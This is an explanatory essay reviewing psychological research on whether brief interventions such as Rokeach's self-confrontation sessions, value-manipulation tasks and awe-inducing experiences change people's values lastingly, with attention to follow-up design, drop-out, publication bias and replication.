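# How durable are brief interventions that aim to change people's values?

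## What counts as a lasting change in values

In psychology and political science, a brief intervention is a treatment that lasts from a few minutes to a few hours and is given once or a few times. In some, people write from a stranger's point of view; in others, a trained volunteer comes to their door; and in the newest, they talk with an AI system. Most cost little and several could reach millions of people, so they interest people who worry about advanced AI. Some of these people favour values-first strategies, which treat improving human values as a priority before or alongside making AI safe, because the values people hold when very powerful AI arrives may shape what they do with it. If so, it matters whether brief interventions delivered to a large population can improve people's values in a way that lasts.

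Few experiments could show whether a brief intervention changes people's values for long. In prejudice research, for example, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 randomised experiments from 2007 to 2019 in *Prejudice Reduction*. Two-thirds of the outcomes were survey measures of attitudes or beliefs, and 7% were measures of behaviour. Of the experiments, 319 tested what the review calls light-touch interventions, meaning brief, cheap and easy to deliver. Only 8% of those 319 measured outcomes a day or more after the treatment, and only 1% did so a month later.

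### Values and what experiments measure instead

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose account of values is among the most influential, defines them in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Nearly everyone approves of kindness, success and safety, but people differ over which to put first when two conflict. A change in someone's values is therefore a change in how they rank these goals.

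Schwartz distinguishes ten broad values and arranges them in a circle, with values that express similar motives next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) lie opposite power and achievement. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, while hedonism falls between stimulation and achievement. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in samples from 67 countries. The distinction between benevolence and universalism matters to anyone who hopes to make humanity kinder, because a person can become more devoted to friends and family without caring more about strangers.

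In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) proposed measuring the ten values with 21 short portraits of imaginary people in the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait for benevolence begins, "It's very important to him to help the people around him," and one for security begins, "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings." One for achievement reads, "Being very successful is important to him. He likes to impress other people."

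Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers correct for each person's average answer, for instance by subtracting it from every score. This also helps in experiments. If a pleasant film puts viewers in a mood to agree a little more with all 21 portraits, their raw benevolence score rises, but the corrected score stays the same because their priorities haven't changed.

Most experiments measure one of four things that are easily mistaken for values. Suppose a woman watches a documentary about refugees.

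- Her attitude is how favourably she views refugees, or a law about them. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate.
- Her beliefs, in the everyday sense, are what she takes to be true, such as how many refugees find work. An attitude is different because it offers, in the words of *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes*, "an evaluation rather than a descriptive statement of fact".
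- Her emotion is the pity she feels as the credits roll, which may be gone by dinner.
- Her behaviour is whether she gives money, or signs a petition.

Any of these can change while her values stay the same. For example, if the documentary corrects a mistaken figure about crime, she may warm to refugees because she cares about security as much as before.

Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from particular attitudes because several values usually lie behind any one opinion. In European data from 2002–3, for example, people who ranked conformity and tradition highly were less likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, while those who ranked universalism or hedonism highly were more likely to agree. A change in someone's answer to that question could come from a change in any of the four values, or in none. Answers to questions about current affairs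 can also change with the news. Schwartz cites research that replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a widely used four-item values measure. The swap substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time.

An intervention could make equality more important to someone without changing their view of a particular policy. People in most countries rate equality as very important, yet gender equality varies widely between countries. Hanel and colleagues take this as a sign that people understand the same value through different examples, such as treating one's children alike, equal pay or an end to racism.

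Values correlate with voting, choice of occupation and much else, but a correlation across people does not show that changing one person's values would change that person's behaviour. As of 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the path from values through attitudes to actual, rather than self-reported, behaviour. Researchers also disagree about whether values change more slowly than attitudes.

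### How an experiment tests whether a change lasts

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. They measure the outcome soon after the treatment and again in the same people days, weeks or months later. The effect at each point is the difference between the groups at that point.

In a hypothetical study, a thousand people rate how warmly they feel towards a minority group, from 0 to 100. Half of them have a conversation about that group and the other half talk about something else. Straight afterwards, the treatment group averages 60 and the control group 50, an effect of 10 points. A month later, the treatment group averages 55 and the control group 51, an effect of 4 points. The retained share is 4 divided by 10, or 40%. Without the control group's second average, the remaining effect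 would look like 5 points, because the treatment group is still that far above the control group's first average. One of those points is drift that affected both groups.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect in the example falls from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.2. For yes-or-no outcomes, they report percentage points instead. If 40% of the control group and 44% of the treatment group support a law, the effect is 4 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 25 people treated.

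The retained share is less certain than a single percentage suggests. Even if all 1,000 people answered the follow-up, the 4-point effect would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The retained share could then plausibly be anything from 15% to 65%, even with no error in the first effect. Noise in the questionnaire can also make a shift look smaller. Schwartz reports reliabilities as low as 0.40 for some of his value scores, where 1 would be perfect. At 0.40, a true shift of 0.2 standard deviations would show up as about 0.13.

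Drop-out is the most serious threat to a follow-up. Suppose the conversation in the example had no lasting effect, and both groups truly average 51 after a month. Suppose 100 of the 500 treated people found the conversation irritating and ignore the second survey, and that those 100 average 35. The remaining 400 then average 55, and the researchers report a lasting 4-point effect that does not exist. Paluck and colleagues repeatedly found studies in which many participants had dropped out by the end, or in which drop-out appeared to differ between groups. Careful researchers therefore compare drop-out across groups and check whether the people who stayed in each group had given similar answers before the treatment.

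A different problem arises when people don't receive the treatment they were assigned. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they took part. If only 300 of the 500 people assigned to a conversation agree to talk, and talking moves them by 10 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 6 points. The lower figure is the relevant one for a mass programme, since some people would decline that too. This analysis doesn't solve the problem of drop-out, because it can't include answers from people who left the study before giving them.

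Researchers can measure what a conversation does to the people who have it by giving a comparison group a placebo, which is a similar conversation on an unrelated subject. People who open the door to a canvasser differ from people who do not, so comparing them with everyone in a control group would mislead. With a placebo, researchers can compare people who opened the door in both groups. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) showed how combining at least two of four practices, including the placebo, makes field experiments cheaper and less prone to bias. They tried all four in a door-to-door canvassing study.

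Calculating a retained share also requires both measurements to come from the same people, or at least the same experiment. Among experiments on peer influence in the Paluck review, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately and 0.31 when they measured it a day or more later. This difference doesn't show that the effects grow, because the immediate average comes from 34 studies and the delayed one from only 7, which may have used stronger treatments.

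### Why first results tend to be too large

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. About half of the papers replicated, by the usual test of a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, which is equivalent to differences of roughly 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

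Published effects can be exaggerated even when no one cheats. Suppose a treatment truly shifts people by 0.2 standard deviations, and a researcher tests it on 25 people with another 25 as controls. Because chance alone can move the averages of such small groups a good deal, only a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations or more will count as statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce one so large less than one time in twenty if the treatment did nothing. The researcher will therefore either find no significant effect or overstate the effect almost threefold or more. If only the significant results are published, a pattern called publication bias, readers see only the exaggerated estimates. In a subsample of 200 papers, the replication team found that about 90% of the claims were statistically significant.

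Its usual sign is that small studies find bigger effects than large ones. The table gives the average effects on prejudice that Paluck and colleagues found. The last column converts them into points of warmth towards Black people on a 0–100 scale, using the spread of answers in a 2016 American survey.

| People in the treatment group | Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) | Points out of 100 |
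|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 | 13 |
| 26–34 | 74 | 0.42 | 9 |
| 35–48 | 75 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 49–77 | 70 | 0.34 | 7 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 | 4 |

The average in the top row is close to the minimum that a study of that size needs to reach significance. Real differences could explain some of the slope, since a small study might use a more intensive treatment. But the slope also appears among laboratory experiments alone, where extending the trend line to a study of unlimited size predicts no change in prejudice. I would not rely on that extrapolation, because the largest studies still found some change. The average for light-touch interventions drops from 0.35 overall to 0.16 in the largest fifth of studies.

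Researchers' freedom to choose which outcome to emphasize adds to the inflation. The 418 prejudice experiments yielded 1,292 estimates, about three each. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 23% chance that at least one will be significant, and may sincerely decide afterwards that it was the one that mattered.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Imagined-contact exercises, in which people spend a few minutes picturing a pleasant meeting with a member of another group, are an obvious candidate because the hoped-for answer is almost explicit in the instructions and the questions usually follow immediately. One classic study of this kind found an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, but the average was 0.10 when many laboratories repeated it. That drop alone is not enough to distinguish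 demand effects from publication bias, since participants in the repeats received similar hints. Measuring later and using a survey that seems unrelated to the treatment both help, but a larger sample does not.

Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and main outcomes before analysing the data, mainly limits their freedom to choose outcomes afterwards. It works only to the extent that they follow the plan. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe 67 checks of articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the checks involved a preregistered study, and in 42 of those the published analysis departed from the plan. In 17 of the 42, the article disclosed none of the departures. Over 90% of the plans named a primary outcome, but fewer than half explained how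 the researchers would clean the data. Some departures are sensible, and the main concern is those that articles don't disclose.

A registered report goes further. The journal reviews the design and accepts the study before anyone knows the result, so it can't reject the study for a null finding. The agreed plan also makes it easier for reviewers to catch undisclosed changes. Neither practice makes participants more candid or keeps them in the study, and a survey taken five minutes after the treatment still can't show whether a change will last until the next year.

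Failed replications also need careful interpretation. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same 274 findings and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether an effect is real. Estimates that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original were much closer to the replication's result. When the first result is large and the second is small, it is usually sensible to assume for now that the effect is small.

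### Four tests for any intervention

The best evidence on whether the effect replicates is a preregistered study by an independent team, with more participants than the original and the same main outcome. Several small studies from one laboratory count for less, because the same selective reporting may have affected all of them.

Showing that a change in values lasts requires a follow-up of the same people, with a control group still in place and similar drop-out in both groups. A follow-up after one day is better than none, but planning years ahead requires one that comes months later at the least. The size of the remaining effect matters as well as its statistical significance, because a large study can detect an effect too small to be useful.

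One test of a change in values is whether it generalises beyond the intervention's topic. A conversation about one minority might make people warmer towards that minority only, towards minorities in general, or towards strangers of every kind. Only the last begins to look like a change in universalism, and Schwartz's circle of values offers a way to check. If universalism has really risen in someone's priorities, benevolence should tend to rise with it, and power and achievement should fall. A rise in the universalism score alone might just mean that participants have learned which answer to choose on the questionnaire.

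Interventions may have smaller effects when delivered at scale, because volunteers in a university laboratory are an easy audience. In the Paluck review, four experiments on diversity training in universities had an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, while the two largest experiments on such training, one of them run with a big company's own employees, averaged 0.07. Even without such a drop, the average change across a population is smaller than the immediate effect on participants, because some people decline to take part and the effect fades. If the invented conversation has an immediate effect of 0.5 standard deviations, half the population agrees to take part, and 40% of the effect survives the month, the population average moves by 0.1 standard deviations. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay people rose by 1.09 standard deviations between 1984 and 2016.

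## Confronting people with their own values

In the late 1960s, the American psychologist Milton Rokeach began trying to change people's values directly. He thought that a change in a single attitude would probably fade, because the attitude would drift back into line with the values beneath it. If the values changed, he argued, attitudes and behaviour would follow, and the change would last. His student McLellan (1974) described the method and its early tests in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*.

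### How self-confrontation works

The method, called self-confrontation, takes one session. In the standard version, students at Michigan State University first ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and a world of beauty, by how important each was to them, then guessed how their fellow students had ranked the same values. The experimenter showed them the actual average ranking from 298 students, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh. He suggested that students cared far more about their own freedom than about anyone else's, and asked them to compare their own rankings with the average.

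In the second half of the session, students stated whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it. The experimenter then showed them a table of earlier students' value rankings, grouped by their answers to the same question. Those active in the movement had ranked equality slightly above freedom, while those who did not sympathise with it had ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. He suggested that opponents of civil rights might be indifferent to other people's freedom. The students compared their own rankings with the table, then marked whether they were satisfied with where they had placed each value.

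A student who thinks of himself as fair-minded might discover that he has ranked freedom second and equality fourteenth, much as people he disapproves of do. In Rokeach's theory, he becomes dissatisfied with himself and moves equality up his list to match how he sees himself. The experimenter can only expose a conflict that already exists. McLellan therefore expected no change in students who did not see themselves as egalitarian, and thought the method could probably move people only towards standards that their society had already taught them.

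### Rokeach's long follow-ups

Rokeach's most thorough test compared students who went through the whole session with a control group who only ranked their values. He surveyed both groups again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. The treated students generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later surveys, the treated students' racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. Rokeach tracked some behaviour for up to 21 months and found that treated students were significantly more likely to take actions such as joining the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

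Joining the NAACP is the most persuasive of these outcomes, because it takes more commitment than moving a word up a list and it happened outside the experiment. The survey results are easier to doubt. The treated students heard an experimenter imply that ranking equality low was selfish, while the control students heard nothing about equality or civil rights. When the treated students saw the same list of values again, some may have remembered which answer he approved of. Rokeach noted that people find the ranking task hard and often suspect they have ranked the values more or less at random, which would make a remembered hint more useful.

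McLellan's own experiment bears on this worry. He surveyed 300 students, randomly assigned them three weeks later to one of four versions of the session or to a control session, and surveyed them again four weeks after that. One version left out the other students' rankings, and another left out the experimenter's interpretation. Neither significantly changed how students ranked freedom or equality, although both drew attention to those two values. McLellan concluded that suggestion alone does not easily make values appear to change. That conclusion is reasonable for the version without the rankings, but the version without the interpretation is weaker support because it also removed the clearest hint about which answer was right.

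An earlier experiment complicates the claim that attitudes follow values. Rokeach gave one group the full session and another a shorter one without the civil rights table. Both groups ranked equality higher when he surveyed them three weeks and three months later, though the shorter session had a somewhat smaller effect. At three months, only the full session had changed attitudes towards Black people and equal rights. Attitudes had changed even less after the shorter session than in the control group. McLellan thought this was because fewer students in the shorter session had noticed the inconsistency in their own views. The civil rights material may also have changed the full-session students' attitudes directly, rather than through their values.

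The method did not always work. Weddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, adapted it for Black students at a southern university. By McLellan's account, students in the treatment group learned that those committed to helping Black people ranked "black value system" second and a world at peace sixteenth, while those less committed ranked peace first. Weddell surveyed some students immediately, some after three weeks and some after six. The treated students differed from the control group in the immediate survey but not at three or six weeks, and their attitudes did not differ at any point. McLellan attributed the immediate result to a demand effect.

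McLellan also defended the theory by arguing that Weddell's students may never have thought of themselves as opposed to peace, in which case the session exposed no real conflict. This could be right, but he acknowledged that no one in this line of research had yet measured how participants saw themselves. Without such a measure, a supporter can explain any result by assuming a conflict when the session worked and none when it failed. Another researcher's result was also awkward for the theory. An ordinary persuasive speech had raised students' ranking of a world of beauty, and the change was still there a month later in a non-random subset of them. McLellan similarly suggested that the speech had worked by self-confrontation.

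Rokeach or his close collaborators ran many of these experiments, long before preregistration was common. By today's standards, his long follow-up is a promising result that an independent team should repeat with a better control group.

*The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes an attempt to influence a mass audience's beliefs and behaviour with a half-hour television programme. Television could reach far more people than a classroom session, but its effects are harder to evaluate, because people who choose to watch half an hour about values probably already cared more about the subject. A fair test therefore needs an intention-to-treat comparison, which counts everyone who was offered the programme, and the many who watched something else dilute the measured effect.

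### Later attempts to change values

Most recent experiments use Schwartz's list of values instead of Rokeach's. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 articles containing 25 experiments. In one of these experiments, Gregory Maio and colleagues (2009) updated self-confrontation. They showed British students an invented ranking of their peers' values, with one group of values at the top. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a short essay in favour of those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them.

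Overall, the students came to rate the favoured values as more important and the opposing values as less important. Schwartz's circle predicts this pattern for a real change in priorities, and a general wish to please would not obviously produce it. However, Maio's team did not check whether the change lasted. They also favoured different values in different groups, including power and achievement in one. If the method works for those values as well as for kindness, its effect may come more from conformity than from people seeing themselves more clearly, and anyone could use it to promote the values they prefer.

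The reviewed experiments used many other techniques. In some, people listed reasons a value was or wasn't important. In others, they thought about their own death, recalled being comforted by a parent or watched scenes from a film. Most of the experiments aimed to make people care more about others, and they generally reported significant changes of small to medium size.

These effects are probably overestimates. Russo and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed articles, and they acknowledge that unsuccessful experiments may have stayed unpublished. Half of the experiments had 82 participants or fewer. With 82 people in two equal groups, a difference must be about 0.44 standard deviations to reach significance in a simple comparison, and several of the effects in the review are close to that threshold, between 0.4 and 0.6. Measuring values before the treatment can lower the threshold,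 but seven of the experiments did not do this.

The largest effects in the review, about two standard deviations, come from a study of four people who spent 180 days sealed in a simulated space habitat. Benevolence became more important to them and universalism less so, as one might expect of people who depend on three companions and see nobody else. Russo and colleagues suggest that adapting to a new environment may be the most effective way to change values, but a study of four people without a control group can't establish that.

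Only two of the 25 experiments measured values weeks or months after the treatment. In one, a Japanese researcher asked 70 women at university to imagine how pleased they would feel if they achieved each value on a list, while another 70 did a similar task. The importance of the values rose at first, but three months later the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues wonder whether Japanese politics at the time had reinforced the last two. The result could also be due to chance, since a few values on a long list may appear to stay higher even if the treatment had no lasting effect.

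The other delayed measurement comes from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), which tested a 30-minute exercise designed to make benevolence more important to people without giving them invented feedback. Participants read evidence that people are more caring than most of us think, ticked off helpful things they had done and described a time they had helped someone. Finally, they wrote an essay to persuade others that caring matters, a step that relies on self-persuasion, people's tendency to be convinced by their own arguments. The control group did similar tasks about how flexible personality is.

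Arieli and colleagues ran three experiments with 142 students in total. The exercise raised benevolence among students in the United States and then in Israel, where it also made them more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, benevolence was still higher four weeks later, by 0.43 standard deviations, according to the review.

This is the best recent evidence that a brief exercise can change a value for more than a day. The control group did comparable work, and a four-week gap makes it less likely that participants were only repeating the message of their essay. But the third experiment had only 29 people in each group. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation either way, although comparing people with their own earlier answers can narrow it.

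The third experiment had no measurement straight after the exercise, so we can't tell how much of its immediate effect lasted. The review's figure of 0.53 for the first experiment can't replace that measurement, because it comes from different students. The exercise also targeted benevolence, and valuing benevolence more doesn't necessarily make people more concerned about strangers.

*What the World Needs Now* reports a similar finding for behaviour. The study of 116 adolescents and young adults tested a programme that combined an uplifting video, acts of kindness and reflection on how those acts related to participants' values. The programme increased helpful behaviour and empathy, and the gains were still there a month later.

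### How values and opinions change without an intervention

Whether such gains are likely to last longer depends partly on how easily values change in ordinary life. Psychologists distinguish a change in the average from rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a class becomes equally more benevolent, the average rises but the order stays the same. According to Russo and colleagues, values change most in adolescence and are moderately to highly stable from young adulthood onwards. When adults' values change, it tends to be around events such as going to university, having a child, migrating or living through a war.

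These findings do not show what happens after an individual changes. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models. In the active updating model, a new experience changes a person's view, and the next change starts from there. In the settled dispositions model, each adult has a baseline formed earlier in life. Events can move the person's answers away from that baseline, but the answers later return to it.

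The two models make different predictions when researchers ask the same people the same question three times. If people update, their second answer should be a better guide to the third than their first answer is, because it includes whatever they have learned since. If they are settled, the first and second answers should be equally good guides, since both are noisy readings of the same fixed level. Kiley and Vaisey put this into a single equation:

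third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It should be 0.5 if everyone is settled and rise towards 1 if people update.

They estimated φ for 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, a large American survey in which the same adults took part three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of these questions and scales (about 40%). Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

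One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all those changes had been temporary, about 129 people, half of the 257, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. A fuller calculation gives about 37, still under 2% of the sample, because some people who had changed for good would be among the expected half. This question showed more updating than most.

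The same researchers reanalysed the data with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They treated each question in each of three groups of respondents as a separate case, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. They deliberately designed the test so that a small number of lasting changes could be enough to favour the updating model.

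The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed some updating in the first analysis. That analysis covered 2006 to 2014, when prominent politicians were changing their positions on gay rights. Church attendance, party membership and going to bars also showed some updating. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that these habits last because other people and institutions help to maintain them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who then expect to see her next week. Younger adults also updated more than older ones on some questions, including whether most people can be trusted.

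Applying this to values requires caution for two main reasons. The survey asked mostly about attitudes and behaviour, and did not measure how people rank Schwartz's ten values. Random error also makes people look more settled than they are, because someone who ticks the wrong box once and the right one next time looks just like someone who briefly changed her mind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also objects that panels running for only a few years can miss lasting changes after major life transitions. Its analysis of six longer panels allows for both a strong early influence and continuing change in adulthood. Even if that is right, the changes it describes follow events much larger than a half-hour exercise.

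### What a settled level predicts for a brief treatment

Suppose a 30-minute exercise raises people's average rating of benevolence by half a point on a six-point scale. If people update, the higher rating becomes their new starting point. Later events will move individuals up and down, but they should affect the treatment and control groups alike, so the gap between the groups remains and the retained share is close to 100%. If people are settled, the exercise affects them roughly as a good mood or a moving news story would. Its influence wears off, the gap closes, and the retained share falls towards zero.

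The change could easily last in some people and fade in others. If one treated person in ten permanently kept the same half-point change and the other nine returned to where they started, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 0.05 points. With a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An experiment with 29 people in each group could not distinguish this result from a complete return to the starting level.

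The settled model does not specify how quickly people return to their settled level. General Social Survey interviews were about two years apart, so a change that lasted a year could have vanished between them. Arieli and colleagues' four-week result and the three-month result from Japan are therefore compatible with either model. Rokeach's results at 15 to 17 months are harder to reconcile with the settled model, which is one reason a careful repeat of his experiment would be valuable.

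A settled level also describes what usually happens to adults, and a treatment designed to change values might do something that ordinary life rarely does. The findings on church and party membership suggest one way this could happen. A student who joins the NAACP after a session like Rokeach's may go to meetings, make friends there and repeatedly hear the case for equality. Her membership might then keep her values changed long after the session stopped having any effect.

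## Experiences of awe

Rokeach tried to change values by making people dissatisfied with themselves. Awe seems to be a more pleasant method, because people only have to look at something vast. A film of mountains could reach millions of people.

Modern research on awe began with a 2003 paper by the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt. They defined awe as the feeling of perceiving something vast and having trouble fitting it into one's existing view of the world, which they called a need for accommodation. A canyon can inspire awe, but so can a scientific theory or a child's first steps, because the vastness need not be physical. Awe is usually pleasant, though a tornado can inspire a frightening kind. Keltner and Haidt also suggested that awe could transform people and reorient their values.

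### How awe might make people kinder

According to *Why Does Awe Have Prosocial Effects*, the prevailing explanation for why awe can make people more generous is that it draws attention away from their own concerns and leaves more of it for the concerns of others. Researchers call this the small-self hypothesis. For example, a woman brooding over an argument with her brother about money might step outside, feel tiny under a sky full of stars, and find the argument petty. She would then be more likely to notice her neighbour struggling with a sofa and offer to help.

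*Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (Piff, Dietze and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known tests, five studies with 2,078 people in total. One was a national survey of 1,519 people in the United States. Those who said they often felt awe gave slightly more of their ten raffle tickets to a stranger (a correlation of 0.12), but a survey can't show that awe was the cause. The other four studies were experiments.

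| Participants | Source of awe | Outcome | Awe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 adults online | Writing about a natural scene that had inspired awe | Ethical choices in imagined situations, from 1 to 7 | 4.24 | 3.60 (a proud moment); 3.60 (an ordinary event) |
| 254 students | Five-minute film of grand landscapes | Raffle points given to a stranger, out of 10 | 5.21 | 4.50 (funny animals); 4.31 (building a kitchen worktop) |
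| 100 adults online | Three-minute film of tornadoes and volcanoes, or of coloured drops hitting milk in slow motion | Equal splits chosen in nine hypothetical sharing games | 6.33 (tornadoes); 5.91 (drops) | 3.87 (building a worktop) |
| 90 students | One minute looking up at eucalyptus trees over 200 feet tall | Pens picked up after an experimenter spilled 11 | 7.70 | 7.02 (a tall building) |

The experiment with the trees is the most convincing because it measured real help and disguised its purpose well. The students thought they were in a study of visual perception, and the experimenter who dropped the pens did not know the hypothesis. The students who had looked at the trees also thought they deserved less money for taking part, an average of $3.57 compared with $5.74 for the other students.

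In all four experiments, Piff and colleagues measured the outcome in the same session in which they induced awe. In one, participants looked up at tall trees for a minute, and right afterward an experimenter dropped some pens to see whether they would help pick them up.

The main difference was statistically significant in all four experiments, but never by a wide margin. Even if the true effects were as large as the reported ones, the chance of all four reaching significance would have been only about one in five. The unbroken run of significant results could be due to luck or publication bias.

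### The average effect across many experiments

Many other researchers have since run similar experiments. In *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined 459 experimental results in a three-level meta-analysis, which allows for several results coming from the same study. On average, awe raised prosocial outcomes (helping, sharing or otherwise benefiting others) by 0.52 standard deviations in published work and 0.64 in unpublished work. These are large effects for a short film or a writing task, but they depend heavily on where and how researchers studied them.

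| Experiments | Results | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In collectivist cultures, such as China | 274 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| In individualist cultures, such as the United States | 181 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Measuring answers to questionnaires | 219 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| Measuring choices in laboratory tasks | 196 | 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| Measuring directly observed behaviour | 44 | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
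| Inducing awe in real settings | 15 | 0.47 | −0.03 to 0.97 |

The clearest of these differences is between cultures. Awe may have a larger effect in societies that put the group before the individual, but research practices and demand effects may also differ between countries. We can't distinguish these explanations from the averages alone.

Directly observed behaviour, such as picking up pens, changed by little more than half as much as questionnaire answers. In the pen test, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations is about half a pen. The difference between observed behaviour and questionnaire answers falls just short of statistical significance, so it may be smaller than it looks. Some experiments took people to an awe-inspiring place instead of showing them a film or asking for a memory, but these produced too few results to rule out an average effect of zero.

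Lin and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in published work than in unpublished work. This is some evidence against publication bias, which should make published effects larger, but it isn't decisive. Students writing unpublished theses can also choose which outcomes to emphasise, and the comparison would be misleading if much of the unpublished work came from countries where effects tend to be larger.

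The results also vary widely. Lin and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.6 across studies, as large as the average effect. If the true effects followed a bell curve, awe would make people less prosocial in about one study in six. Some of that variation may come from differences in the kind of awe and in the people who feel it. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* cites research in which threatening awe made people with low self-esteem less helpful.

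### What happened when another team repeated the experiments

*A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* (Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues, September 2026) reported six experiments, four of which measured prosocial outcomes. All four made people feel awe, but none had a significant effect on those outcomes.

The two largest studies had 625 and 570 participants, who watched a film or wrote about a memory. Both used a questionnaire about people's general tendency to help others. In the first, the average score on its five-point scale was 3.24 after awe, 3.24 after amusement and 3.21 after a neutral film. The differences in the second were similarly tiny. Both studies could have missed a brief effect. The questionnaire asks people what they are usually like, which four minutes of scenery would hardly change, and participants also answered many other questions in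 the same session, so the feeling may have worn off. But a brief effect would do little to support the idea that awe changes values, because a lasting change would have to affect people's usual concern for others and outlast a long questionnaire.

Graziosi and colleagues then ran a preregistered, close replication of the 2015 writing experiment, using the original materials and 188 people instead of 75. The awe group again made the most ethical choices, averaging 4.26, compared with 4.06 for the pride group and 3.83 for the ordinary-event group, but the difference was not significant. The awe group scored about 0.26 standard deviations above the average of the other two groups, less than half the original difference of about 0.55. The margin of error is about 0.3 either way, so the result is compatible with no effect and, barely, with the original effect.

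The repeat does not refute the original finding. Its estimate is close to Lin and colleagues' average of 0.28 for individualist cultures, and reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 200 people in each group, while the repeat had between 55 and 75. The immediate effect in Western countries is most likely between zero and 0.3 standard deviations.

A related claim is that awe makes people humbler. FORRT's *Awe and humility*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt, from 2024, which failed. People in the awe group disclosed about the same ratio of strengths to weaknesses as people in the neutral group. The attempt appeared in an undergraduate research journal, so it deserves only modest weight.

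More favourable evidence comes from *Building bridges with awe* (Changcheng, 2025), which reports two experiments in which heterosexual people expressed less prejudice towards LGBT people after exposure to awe-inspiring nature than after a control task. Nature is unrelated to sexuality, so if the result holds, it is an impressive case of the generalisation that a real rise in universalism should produce. But participants reported their own prejudice, and the finding needs independent replication with a later measurement.

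### Whether feeling small is the reason

Even where awe does make people kinder, the small-self hypothesis may not explain why. In three of their experiments, Piff and colleagues asked participants whether they felt small or sensed something greater than themselves. People who agreed more strongly tended to be more generous. Once the researchers accounted for those answers, the difference in generosity between the awe group and the others was no longer significant.

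This pattern fits the hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the researchers changed only how much awe people felt and didn't vary the feeling of smallness separately. Another effect of awe, such as a sense of connection to other people, could be making them generous, while the feeling of smallness occurs alongside it without contributing.

When Graziosi and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiment, writing about awe again strongly increased people's sense of "something greater than myself", but it did not significantly change their ethical choices. Awe therefore seems to produce at least part of the small-self feeling, but it remains doubtful that this feeling leads to better behaviour. Many researchers also regard the small self as one component of awe, and on that view the experiment confirmed only that recalling awe makes people feel it.

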